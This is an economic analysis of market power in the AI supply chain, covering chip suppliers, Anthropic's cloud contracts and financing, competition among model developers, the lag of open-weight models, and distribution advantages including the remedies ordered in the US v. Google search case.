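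ASML, TSMC and the three memory makers were all established companies long before 2022. So were the six suppliers that Klein found have been receiving most of the extra investment in data centres: Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC.

### Why losing supply matters more than price

A monopolist usually does harm by charging too much. But Akimitsu points out that this matters little when its product is a tiny part of the customer's costs. He uses the standard formula for an input's share of the cost of a product:

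θ = p × x / C

where p is the input's price, x the quantity that goes into each unit of the product, and C the total cost of that unit. A 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the cost of the product by θ per cent.

Suppose a material makes up 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost and its price rises tenfold. If the manufacturer uses the same amount as before, the chip costs only 0.9 per cent more. But if the supplier stops selling and there is no substitute, the manufacturer can't make the chip at all. The supplier's power therefore comes mostly from being able to refuse to sell. Akimitsu's main example is gallium, the metal that China has restricted.

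The argument works best for minerals and less well for finished AI chips, which are a large part of the cost of a data centre. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's products made up about 30 per cent of Microsoft's and Meta's capital spending in 2024. At that share, a 10 per cent rise in Nvidia's prices would add 3 per cent to those companies' capital spending, which is billions of dollars. Nvidia can hurt its customers by raising prices as well as by withholding supply.

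When chips are scarce, a company's growth also depends on whether it can get them. The OECD notes that chip makers have high fixed costs and long development times, so supply responds slowly when demand rises. It sees a risk that large companies, or those that work at several layers of the AI supply chain, will get preferential access. A start-up that can afford the chips may still have to wait for them. According to Epoch AI, the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, most likely because demand from two entrants, OpenAI and Anthropic, tightened the market for everyone else.

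### Nvidia and the companies that buy from it

AI has changed Nvidia more than it has changed any other established company. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. By 2024 data centres brought in about 88 per cent of its revenue, and in the quarter ending in January 2026 its data centre revenue was 75 per cent higher than a year earlier.

Nvidia's share of AI chips is larger by value than by computing power, partly because Google and Amazon get their own chips more cheaply. Stead and Hobbs put its share by value at 83 per cent in early 2026, and Akimitsu reports that one firm, evidently Nvidia, supplies about 86 per cent of AI chips. An 86 per cent share alone adds 7,396 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of just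 over 13 million H100s, about 65 per cent of the world's total.

Google and Amazon are Nvidia's most serious rivals and also among its largest customers. About three quarters of Google's compute comes from its TPU chips, which it develops with Broadcom. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The third-quarter shipments equalled about half of all the TPU compute Google owned at the end of 2025.

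If these chips take a lot of business from Nvidia, the leaders of the chip market will change, but the business will have moved from one set of incumbents to another. TSMC need not lose anything, because it packages most advanced AI chips, whoever designs them.

Nvidia and the hyperscalers depend on each other. Five hyperscalers account for about half of Nvidia's data centre revenue, and at least two of them could replace some of Nvidia's chips with their own. OpenAI and Anthropic have no chips of their own in production on that scale, and they depend on the same five companies for most of their computing.

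### What the contracts commit developers to

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Akimitsu describes it as a first American attempt to look beyond the models and examine how such deals affect access to computing power and other inputs. To sell shares to the public, Anthropic has since had to publish many of the terms of its own deals.

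By November 2026 Anthropic had signed for $895.4 billion of compute and infrastructure, according to the newsletter writer Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Of this, it owes three hyperscalers at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses what they provide:

- Google: $121.3 billion, from April 2026 to July 2033.
- Amazon: $110.0 billion, from May 2026 to April 2036.
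- Microsoft: $44.9 billion, from November 2026 to June 2033.

If Anthropic used only $100 billion worth of Google's capacity over the life of the contract, it would still owe the other $21.3 billion. It can end its contract with Amazon only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Its terms with Microsoft are a little looser, since it can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not yet delivered.

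Much of Anthropic's own revenue is not guaranteed, because many customers can cut their use or leave at short notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic has been offering discounts to business customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, but in June 2026 it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. In the year after September 2026 it must pay $69.8 billion on its commitments, slightly more than a full year of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It can afford this for now, with about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. But it needs revenue to keep growing quickly, and it has told investors it expects growth to slow.

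Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors. It warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", and that they might learn things about its business that would help them compete with it. Teece saw this danger for inventors who depend on somebody else's specialised assets. A hyperscaler could benefit from its position without cutting Anthropic off, for example by giving its own models the newest chips first.

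### When the supplier lends the customer the money

The same companies also finance Anthropic. Commentators call this *circular financing*, in which a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that uses the money to buy from the supplier.

Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic is an unusually pure example. An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom and owes it rent every quarter. Under an agreement from March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of that rent in notes, which are promises by Anthropic to pay later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Anthropic can use the notes only to cover the rent and can't draw any of the money as cash.

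Interest is 9 per cent a year, and Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it. Ten billion dollars of notes would grow to about $15.6 billion if Anthropic left them unpaid for five years. The rate is 13 per cent on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement.

Google and Amazon have also attached conditions to their funding of Anthropic. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and some of Amazon's depends on how much computing capacity is in place. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how hard they are to meet.

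Manufacturers have long lent customers the money to buy their products. This financing lets Anthropic expand faster than its own revenue would allow, and it gives Broadcom a large customer. It also makes demand for chips look more independent of suppliers' money than it is. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Broadcom would lose sales and loan repayments at the same time, and other suppliers with both contracts and investments would also lose on both.

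The financing has not given these companies formal control of Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the shares it issues mainly to business partners carry no votes, and a company owned by the founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. Any power suppliers have over Anthropic must come mostly from what it owes them and needs from them.

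### Do the biggest customers now have the upper hand?

OpenAI and Anthropic may be becoming large enough customers to dictate terms to their suppliers. Amazon would have trouble finding another customer the size of Anthropic, whose minimum commitment alone makes up about 19 per cent of the future business that Amazon's cloud division has under contract. Amazon's chip programme may depend on Anthropic even more. Epoch calculates that if Trainium2 chips made up half of Anthropic's computing capacity, measured by power use, at the end of 2025, Anthropic was using around 58 per cent of all the Trainium2 chips that Amazon had deployed.

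Both developers also use several suppliers. OpenAI, which once relied on Microsoft, has added Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic has spent years building software that moves work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can use whichever suits the job. In Dahl's terms, this weakens each supplier's power over Anthropic, because Anthropic can turn to another if one makes demands.

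Anthropic even rents computing from a direct competitor. In May 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX, the owner of xAI, $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The deal gave it all of xAI's first large data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of the second. By October it had signed for up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX. SpaceX's willingness to rent a whole data centre to a rival suggests that Anthropic is a very attractive customer. But either side could end the May agreements with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). The first data centre alone equalled about a quarter of all the compute Anthropic had been using five months earlier, so losing it at such short notice would harm Anthropic's business.

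Anthropic and OpenAI are growing faster than their suppliers as a group. Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year, You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Spending and computing power are different units, but Epoch's estimates of capacity also show the two companies growing faster. In Epoch's illustration, the two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and expand a third faster than everybody else. They would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five.

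Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable compute by 2028, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects them to be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so half of the new capacity could outperform everything built before it.

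Both projections assume that the companies can keep raising money and that the factories can keep up. They also concern who uses compute rather than who owns it. If OpenAI and Anthropic used 80 per cent of it but rented every chip they used, the hyperscalers would still own the data centres and collect the rent, though they would be dangerously dependent on two customers.

Anthropic is setting up data centres for its own use under a programme called Anthropic Direct, and for this reason Klein counts it and OpenAI as future hyperscalers. But Anthropic will lease the capacity from outside partners, which will obtain the land, power and buildings and manage the sites. Its rent over five years comes to $125.2 billion before interest. Anthropic will have more control over the equipment and will depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft as landlords, though not necessarily as suppliers. Google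 designs TPUs, for example, and Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Broadcom planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

Ownership of chips and data centres best fits the add-on case in the classification, because incumbents have gained by owning expensive equipment and renting it out. OpenAI and Anthropic's growing strength as customers fits the case of entrants who gain by familiar means, since large buyers have always been able to put pressure on their suppliers. The evidence here does not yet place anyone in the right-hand column. The balance between the two familiar cases could shift within a few years if the developers come to own much of the compute they use. Epoch's next ownership estimates would be the place to look for that change.

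## Have new companies broken into AI models, and can they stay?

Incumbents own most of the machines that AI runs on, but newer companies have done much better at making the models. Of the three developers with the strongest public models in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic are entrants and Google is an incumbent. The two entrants' chances of staying there depend partly on whether the market can support several companies, which economists have been unsure about since ChatGPT appeared.

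### Why the market might end with one winner

One reason to expect a monopoly is the high upfront cost of developing a model. A developer has to pay for computing power, data and engineers before it can sell anything, and it pays the same amount whether the model attracts a thousand users or a billion. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens (fragments of words) written by GPT-4o, which was probably close to what the computing cost.

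The average cost of a million tokens is

A = F / q + c

where F is the cost of training, q the number of millions of tokens the developer sells, and c the cost of producing a million more. If F is $130 million and c is $10, the average falls as sales grow:

| Tokens sold | Training cost per million | Running cost per million | Average cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | $13.00 | $10.00 | $23.00 |
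| 100 trillion | $1.30 | $10.00 | $11.30 |
| 1,000 trillion | $0.13 | $10.00 | $10.13 |

A developer selling 10 trillion tokens has about twice the average cost of a rival selling 100 trillion, so the rival could make a profit at a price that would lose the smaller company money. But the advantage shrinks at larger volumes, and growing from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens lowers the average cost by only about 10 per cent. These volumes are realistic. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's AI service for businesses handled 100 trillion tokens in a single quarter of 2025.

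The barrier stays high because training keeps getting more expensive. Korinek and Vipra cite research showing that spending on computing for leading AI systems had roughly tripled every year. Three more years at that rate would raise a $130 million training cost to nearly $4 billion. A developer selling 100 trillion tokens would then have an average cost of about $48 per million tokens, up from $11.30.

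Size also lets a company spread its training costs over many industries, because one model can edit documents, plan holidays and check computer code. Economists call this economies of scope. Companies can also use people's conversations with a chatbot to improve it. Korinek and Vipra thought this did help, but was not the main source of better models. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that it can even favour a company that is behind, if each extra batch of data improves a model much less than the last. Chatbots also lack the strongest advantage of a social network, because users gain little when their friends join.

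Latecomers face some obstacles that the first developers didn't. By 2024, 79 per cent of American news sites were blocking the programs that OpenAI uses to collect text, so a new developer may have to pay for material that earlier ones collected for free. Researchers also prefer to work where there is plenty of computing power, which makes it expensive to hire them away from the leading developers.

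These arguments looked stronger in 2023 than they did a year later. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an earlier draft of the same paper, described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead. They expected the market for the best models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several can, with intense competition only among weaker models. By November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. In users' side-by-side comparisons of answers, OpenAI's best model had an expected win rate of only 57.7 per cent against Anthropic's, then ranked fourth. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

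Selling at running cost leaves nothing to pay for training, so competition like this can't go on indefinitely. The number of developers that can survive is at most

n = M / F

where M is what all customers together pay each year beyond running costs, and F is now what each developer must spend on training each year to keep up. If M is $60 billion and F is $5 billion, 12 developers can survive. If M then doubles while F triples, there is room for only eight, even though the market has grown. Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

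So far the market seems to have kept pace with training costs. One estimate put the generative AI market at $3 billion in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was taking in revenue at a rate of almost $70 billion a year, more than twenty times as much. Training costs that tripled every year would have risen 27-fold in three years, but the total market also includes sales by OpenAI, Google and others. The comparison is crude because revenue also has to cover the cost of running models, but it doesn't suggest that the room for competitors has been shrinking fast.

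### More developers and lower prices

The OECD has found plenty of competition in AI models, although it worries about most other layers of AI supply. It counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, while the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. These counts can overstate competition if most developers are far behind, so the OECD also tracks the "AI Economic Frontier", the best performance available at each price. The number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight over about three years. The eight include large technology companies and newcomers from the US and China. A place on the frontier lasts only a few months.

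The OECD's quality-adjusted price index, which covers the whole market, fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half every year. Demirer and colleagues tracked only the cheapest model at a fixed level of ability and found a much steeper fall. The cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much after two years. These falls don't necessarily mean much lower bills for customers. The average price that businesses paid per token was fairly stable during 2025 because they kept moving to better models. The OECD adds that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

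Demirer and colleagues studied businesses that build AI models into their own software, mostly using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hundreds of models. The number of developers on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, but most of the newcomers specialised in open-weight models. By December, 75 of the 85 were in the open-weight group. The closed group had only ten, the same number as in April. These counts include every developer that ever appeared, so they don't fall when one leaves. Entering the market has been fairly easy for developers that give their models away, and much harder for those that, like OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their models closed and charge for access.

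The leading company on OpenRouter changed several times in 2025. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50 per cent early in the year, Google's reached just over 40 per cent by the middle of the year, and xAI led for a time after releasing a fast, cheap coding model in late August. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60 per cent of use, and none of them had existed in February.

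Customers mostly weren't leaving one developer for another. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its previous model fell by almost as much as use of the new one rose, while use of the main Google and OpenAI models hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have attracted new use without taking much from other models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop where economists discussed this research, also reports that demand for a new model rarely comes from another developer's users. A developer can therefore lose its lead in a fast-growing market even if it keeps all its customers. If it still handles 50 requests when the market grows from 100 to 200, its share drops from 50 to 25 per cent.

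Microsoft's records also suggest that its business customers tend to stick with one model. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 to 50 per cent between mid-2023 and mid-2025. But most of the firms that used several still did more than 90 per cent of their work with one, so they seem to be mainly trying the others out. This loyalty helps entrants while demand is growing, because they can find new customers without winning over anybody else's. If growth slows, it will protect whichever companies are ahead at the time.

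### Who leads, and who owns the leaders

Market shares for AI models are hard to obtain, as the OECD notes, and depend on what one counts. Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023 OpenAI received 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 per cent and Google 7 per cent. But Microsoft was selling products built on OpenAI's models. The two companies add 2,421 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration if they are counted as separate sellers, and 4,761 if they are counted as a single supplier of models.

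More recent figures suggest a more even market. On OpenRouter, the largest developer's share ranged from about 25 to 50 per cent in 2025. In Akimitsu's figures for July 2026, also from one platform of this kind, the leader has 19 per cent and the concentration index is near 1,150. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and young companies, and its data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, so they probably understate OpenAI's position.

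In 2025, concentration on OpenRouter was much higher within particular uses than across the platform as a whole, because different developers led in different fields. The index was close to 8,000 for translation, and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. A company that needs a model for one purpose may therefore have fewer good options than the overall figures imply.

Larger companies have since taken control of several companies that entered the market, or hired away most of their staff.

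| Developer | Type | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Entrant | Among the three leaders, with Microsoft as an early backer |
| Anthropic | Entrant | Among the three leaders, with Amazon and Google as backers |
| Google DeepMind | Incumbent | Among the three leaders, and wholly owned by Google's parent company |
| xAI | Entrant with an incumbent owner | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 |
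| Inflection AI | Entrant | Lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Entrant | Makes the leading open-weight model, with Alibaba and Tencent as backers |

Within 17 months of its founding, xAI had one of the three highest-ranked models. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that the market was contestable for anyone willing to spend enough, but very few people can spend as much as its founder, Elon Musk. xAI has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, since February 2026, according to International Business Times UK. The merger made the entrant a division of an incumbent, with Musk still in charge. xAI's rise is good evidence that a newcomer could catch up with the leaders, but not that one could do so without a fortune.

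In March 2024 Microsoft paid Inflection AI $650 million in a licensing deal and hired its co-founders and most of its staff. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. These deals gave large companies the start-ups' talent without a formal acquisition, and the Inflection deal drew competition authorities' attention as a possible takeover in disguise. Korinek and Vipra think an important reason for such deals was that rising costs were reducing the number of developers the market could support.

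### How long a lead lasts, and what it is worth

Open-weight models limit what the leading AI companies can charge, because customers can switch to them once they are good enough for the job. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best closed ones on its index of general capability. In May 2026, it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, a gap in ability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

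The most recent estimate, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

The gap may be wider in practice than these averages suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Models can do well on public tests partly because they have seen the questions in training. The lag also varies by subject, and in October 2026 Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

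A short lead gives a developer little time to recover its costs. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and loses all its advantage once an equally good open-weight model appears. To recover the training cost, the developer would have to earn $750 million a month beyond its running costs with a four-month lead, or $375 million a month with an eight-month lead.

In practice, closed models keep many of their customers for longer. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with equal test scores. Yet the open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter peaked at 45 per cent in August 2025 and had fallen back to about 25 per cent by December. If every open-weight token cost a tenth as much as a closed one, that 25 per cent of tokens would account for only about 3 per cent of spending.

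The discount is smaller for the best open-weight models. They cost 60 per cent as much as the leading closed model in September 2026, according to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software. At that price, open-weight models that handled a quarter of all tokens would account for about 17 per cent of spending.

Customers may pay extra because they trust a familiar brand, want better support, worry about privacy or notice differences in quality that tests miss. Another explanation, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, is that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, while the price of a task drops sharply once an open-weight model can do it. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their profits on the newest uses of AI and have to keep paying for research to keep earning them.

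They can't easily make up for this by cutting prices to sell more. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that ran the same open-weight model at different prices, and found that a 1 per cent cut in price went with about 1.1 per cent more use, so revenue hardly changed. Some of the extra use probably came from competitors, so if all sellers cut prices together, they would gain less and their total revenue would probably fall in the short run. Over several years, cheaper AI could still create much more demand as businesses find new uses for it.

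Free, open-weight models are a bigger threat to OpenAI and Anthropic than to Google, Amazon or Meta, which have large businesses besides selling models. Amazon, for example, rents out computers, so it can profit when customers run a free model on them. These models spread the benefits of AI, but they can also strengthen incumbents by making it harder for newer companies to earn enough to stay independent.

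Open-weight models don't necessarily make their developers rich either, since anyone with enough computing power can run a published model and sell access to it. In late 2025, customers could buy access to each of 14 open-weight models from at least ten companies. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data, so other companies can run and adapt such models but can't rebuild them from scratch. If Moonshot AI, Amazon and the others stopped publishing new models, the pressure on closed models would fade as the existing open ones became outdated.

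### Could AI research by AI make a lead permanent?

So far, followers have kept catching up. Korinek and Vipra describe an intelligence feedback loop that could change this. A developer with a better model can use it for research and build the next model sooner, and that model speeds up research again. If further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly, the leader could keep extending its lead until it dominates the market.

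Faster research can widen the gap in ability between two AI developers without lengthening the leader's lead in months. Suppose both improve at a speed that depends only on how good their own models are, and one is four months behind. The developer that is behind will reach every level of ability four months after the leader, however fast they both improve. But if models gain five points a month on some scale instead of one, the gap in ability will be twenty points instead of four. The same four-month lead could then bring in far more money, which the leader could spend on computing power that its rival can't afford.

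Followers can also learn from the leader by reading its published research, hiring its staff, or training their models on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation). Leaders have become more secretive since ChatGPT came out, and a developer could prevent distillation by keeping its best model for its own use.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI is speeding up its own development. In October, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant acceleration in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, compared with just over a quarter of Google's new code two years earlier, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited Gemini 4 Argon's unusually strong results to more computing power and investment. A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu,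 said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the effect was very recent or had not yet shown up in the company's overall measures.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but still fell short. AI systems can still speed up a lot of research, for example by writing code and running experiments. But a developer that relies on people for new ideas can't leave its rivals behind just by running more copies of its model.

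The best evidence on the other side comes from *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR used data published by OpenAI on how badly the company's models predict text they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. This error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, even though the usual relationship between computing power and error would have suggested a slowdown. OpenAI's methods or resources had evidently changed. But the figures cover only one company, and the speed of improvement isn't enough to tell whether people or AI systems were responsible.

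If the feedback loop were already strong, followers should be falling further behind. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag rose only from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, and Raschka put the best open-weight model in December about three months behind. The two estimates use different measures, so a small change could go unnoticed, though there is no sign of a leader pulling far ahead. But these comparisons cover only released models. A developer using a much stronger model privately for its own research could build a longer lead before outsiders could measure it.

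## Do companies that already have the customers gain most?

ChatGPT became the most widely used AI assistant and is still ahead, even though OpenAI had no phone, browser or office software to put it in at launch. Google, Microsoft and Meta could add AI to products that billions of people already used, and distribution is where incumbents should be most likely to have an advantage. Large companies in other industries, such as retailers and manufacturers, also have customers already. They mostly buy AI rather than sell it, but they may get more out of it than smaller competitors.

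### How an existing product brings in users

A *default* is what people get if they make no choice, such as the search engine in a new phone's browser. Suppose a share d of users always keeps the default, and a share p of the others prefers a rival product. The rival's share of all users is then

R = (1 − d) × p

If 60 per cent of people never change the default and 70 per cent of the rest prefer the rival, the rival gets only 28 per cent of users, even though most people who made a choice chose it.

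Google's search engine is the best-documented example. *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), a federal judge's ruling in the American government's case against the company, describes how Google paid phone makers, mobile networks and browser developers to make its search engine the default. Google paid them more than $26 billion in 2021. About half of all American searches went through the defaults covered by these contracts, and another 20 per cent went through copies of Google's Chrome browser that people had downloaded themselves.

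Defaults can also improve the product. Search engines learn from what people type and click, so the engine with the most users learns fastest. Of 3.7 million different search phrases in one week's data, 93 per cent appeared only on Google and 4.8 per cent only on Microsoft's Bing.

*Bundling* means supplying several products together. Suppose a worker's office software includes an AI assistant that he values at $15 a month, while a separate assistant is worth $25 to him but costs $20. The bundled assistant leaves him $15 better off and the separate one only $5, so he uses the worse product. A seller can also make one product a condition of getting another, for example by refusing to license an app store to a phone maker that won't install the seller's search engine.

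*Switching costs* discourage customers from leaving a supplier. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that a business may have adapted its data, working methods, security and staff training to one company's products, and would have to redo much of that work if it left. The OECD expects security worries to add to these costs as AI agents are integrated more deeply into companies' computer systems. It thinks such worries could also push customers towards large suppliers that sell AI and security software together.

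Some economists expect these advantages to be weaker in AI than they were in search and social media. In *Contested Ground*, Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) attribute the dominance of earlier internet companies to three things: each new user made the service more valuable to the others, user data improved the product, and services were free, so newcomers couldn't undercut them. Like Korinek and Vipra, they think the first two matter less for chatbots. They add that chatbots are expensive enough to run that developers charge for the better versions. They also find that businesses often use several AI suppliers at once to avoid being locked in.

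Three of the four economists have advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases. Their argument about price fits businesses better than the general public, since many people use chatbots for free. Businesses may also use several suppliers mainly as insurance. Microsoft's records, discussed earlier, suggest that most firms with several models still do nearly all their work with one. Asoni and colleagues warn that the old advantages could return if AI products come to rely more on each customer's own data.

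### ChatGPT and the assistants that came built in

Meta AI reached a billion monthly users 20 months after its launch, and Google's Gemini took about 41 months, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion, but OpenAI was counting weekly users, a stricter measure than monthly users.

| Assistant | Where people already had it | Company's own count | Sensor Tower's estimate of monthly users, May 2026 | Share of visits to AI websites, October 2026 |
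|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Nowhere | 1.2 billion a week (September 2026) | 1.1 billion | 55.7% |
| Gemini | Android, Chrome, Google Search | 1 billion a month (August 2026) | 662 million | 24.2% |
| Claude | Nowhere | None published | 245 million | 11.5% |
| Meta AI | WhatsApp, Instagram | 1 billion a month (May 2025) | Not given | Not given |

Sensor Tower, a market research firm, uses the same method to produce the estimates for every app. Its figure for Gemini was about a quarter lower than the 900 million that Google announced the same month. The website shares come from Similarweb, another research firm, as reported by 林 (2026) in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*.

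Meta AI's figures show that an assistant can have many users who each use it very little. In March 2025 Google estimated that Meta AI handled a little over 200 million queries a day, compared with 1.2 billion for ChatGPT and 140 million for Gemini. With a billion monthly users, that would be only about six queries per user each month. Putting Meta AI inside WhatsApp made it very easy to try, but evidently didn't make most people rely on it.

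Microsoft's Copilot had similar advantages, because Windows and Microsoft's office software are on most office computers. OpenAI calculated in December 2024 that ChatGPT had about 85 per cent of the American market, while Copilot and the AI search company Perplexity together had about 5 per cent. Microsoft has had some success selling Copilot to businesses. In January 2026 it reported 15 million paid users of the Copilot built into its office software, though that was about 3 per cent of the more than 450 million people whose employers paid for the software.

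Gemini is the best evidence that distribution helps. Its share of visits to AI websites rose from 13.6 to 24.2 per cent in the year to October 2026. ChatGPT's share of app use fell below half for the first time in 2026 (Hale, June 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). But Gemini has also become a better product, so the figures don't show how much of its rise came from distribution through Android and Chrome. The website figures probably understate Gemini's use as well, because Similarweb counts only visits to websites. Google's count of a billion users also leaves out the AI features in Gmail and Google Docs, and AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of Google Search that has more than a billion monthly users of its own.

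Distribution can't explain the later changes in share. Gemini's share of website visits peaked at about 27.8 per cent in May 2026 and then declined, while ChatGPT's recovered slightly. Claude's grew fastest, from 2.3 to 11.5 per cent in a year, although its developer, Anthropic, has no phone, browser or social network. A newcomer can still win many users if they think its product is better, either overall or for a particular job.

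The market is concentrated despite this competition. The three website shares in the table give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,820, equivalent to roughly 2.6 equal-sized companies. That is far above both the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market and Akimitsu's figure of about 1,150 for the use of leading models. App developers can switch models easily and often try several, while people who use a chatbot directly are much more concentrated on one company, which is an entrant.

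OpenAI now has some of the power over distribution that it once lacked, because it can offer its next product to 1.2 billion weekly users, just as Google did with its own users. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, has said that ChatGPT's search-like queries amount to about 20 per cent of Google's, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). That comparison depends on OpenAI's own definition, which counts a query whenever a question makes ChatGPT search the web.

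Google's search business has held up so far. Searches in Apple's Safari browser fell for the first time in 22 years, which an Apple executive thought might be due to chatbots. But Mehta found that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's results, had raised the number of American searches by 1.5 to 2 per cent. He also found that people were not yet using chatbots much for commercial searches, which matter most to advertisers. Google was adding AI to its established business to protect it, while also using AI to build a new one.

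### What the American court ordered

The government sued Google over ordinary search, and at the first trial nobody testified that chatbots were a near-term threat to it. By the hearing on remedies in 2025, the very first witness was talking about them. Mehta described AI as a highly competitive field with many newcomers and plenty of capital, and said the remedies had to stop Google from carrying its dominance in search over into AI. He accepted some of the government's proposals and rejected others:

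| Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|
| End exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome and Gemini | Ordered |
| Stop making one Google app a condition of getting another | Ordered |
| Limit agreements for default placement to one year | Ordered |
| Give qualified competitors some of Google's search data | Ordered, but for less data than the government wanted |
| Stop paying partners for default placement | Rejected |
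| Sell the Chrome browser | Rejected |
| Stop favouring Google's own products | Rejected |

Mehta saw a good argument for banning payments, because phone makers would have had a reason to look for other partners. But he thought most would keep Google as the default, since it was the best search engine. Google would have received much the same traffic without paying, and Apple and others would have lost billions of dollars. He refused to order the sale of Chrome partly because Google had also gained its position lawfully, through the quality of its search engine.

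In the dispute over how strictly the rules should apply to AI, Google wanted to remain free to require phone makers to install Gemini if they wanted Google Maps or YouTube. The US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this in its December *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), reasoning that Google could otherwise repeat with AI what it had done illegally with search. Google also argued that it should face looser rules for AI because it had little power in that market, but the court replied that remedies need not be limited to products a company dominates. The court named OpenAI among the companies that should easily remain eligible for Google's data, so a new entrant may benefit from assets that an incumbent built up over decades.

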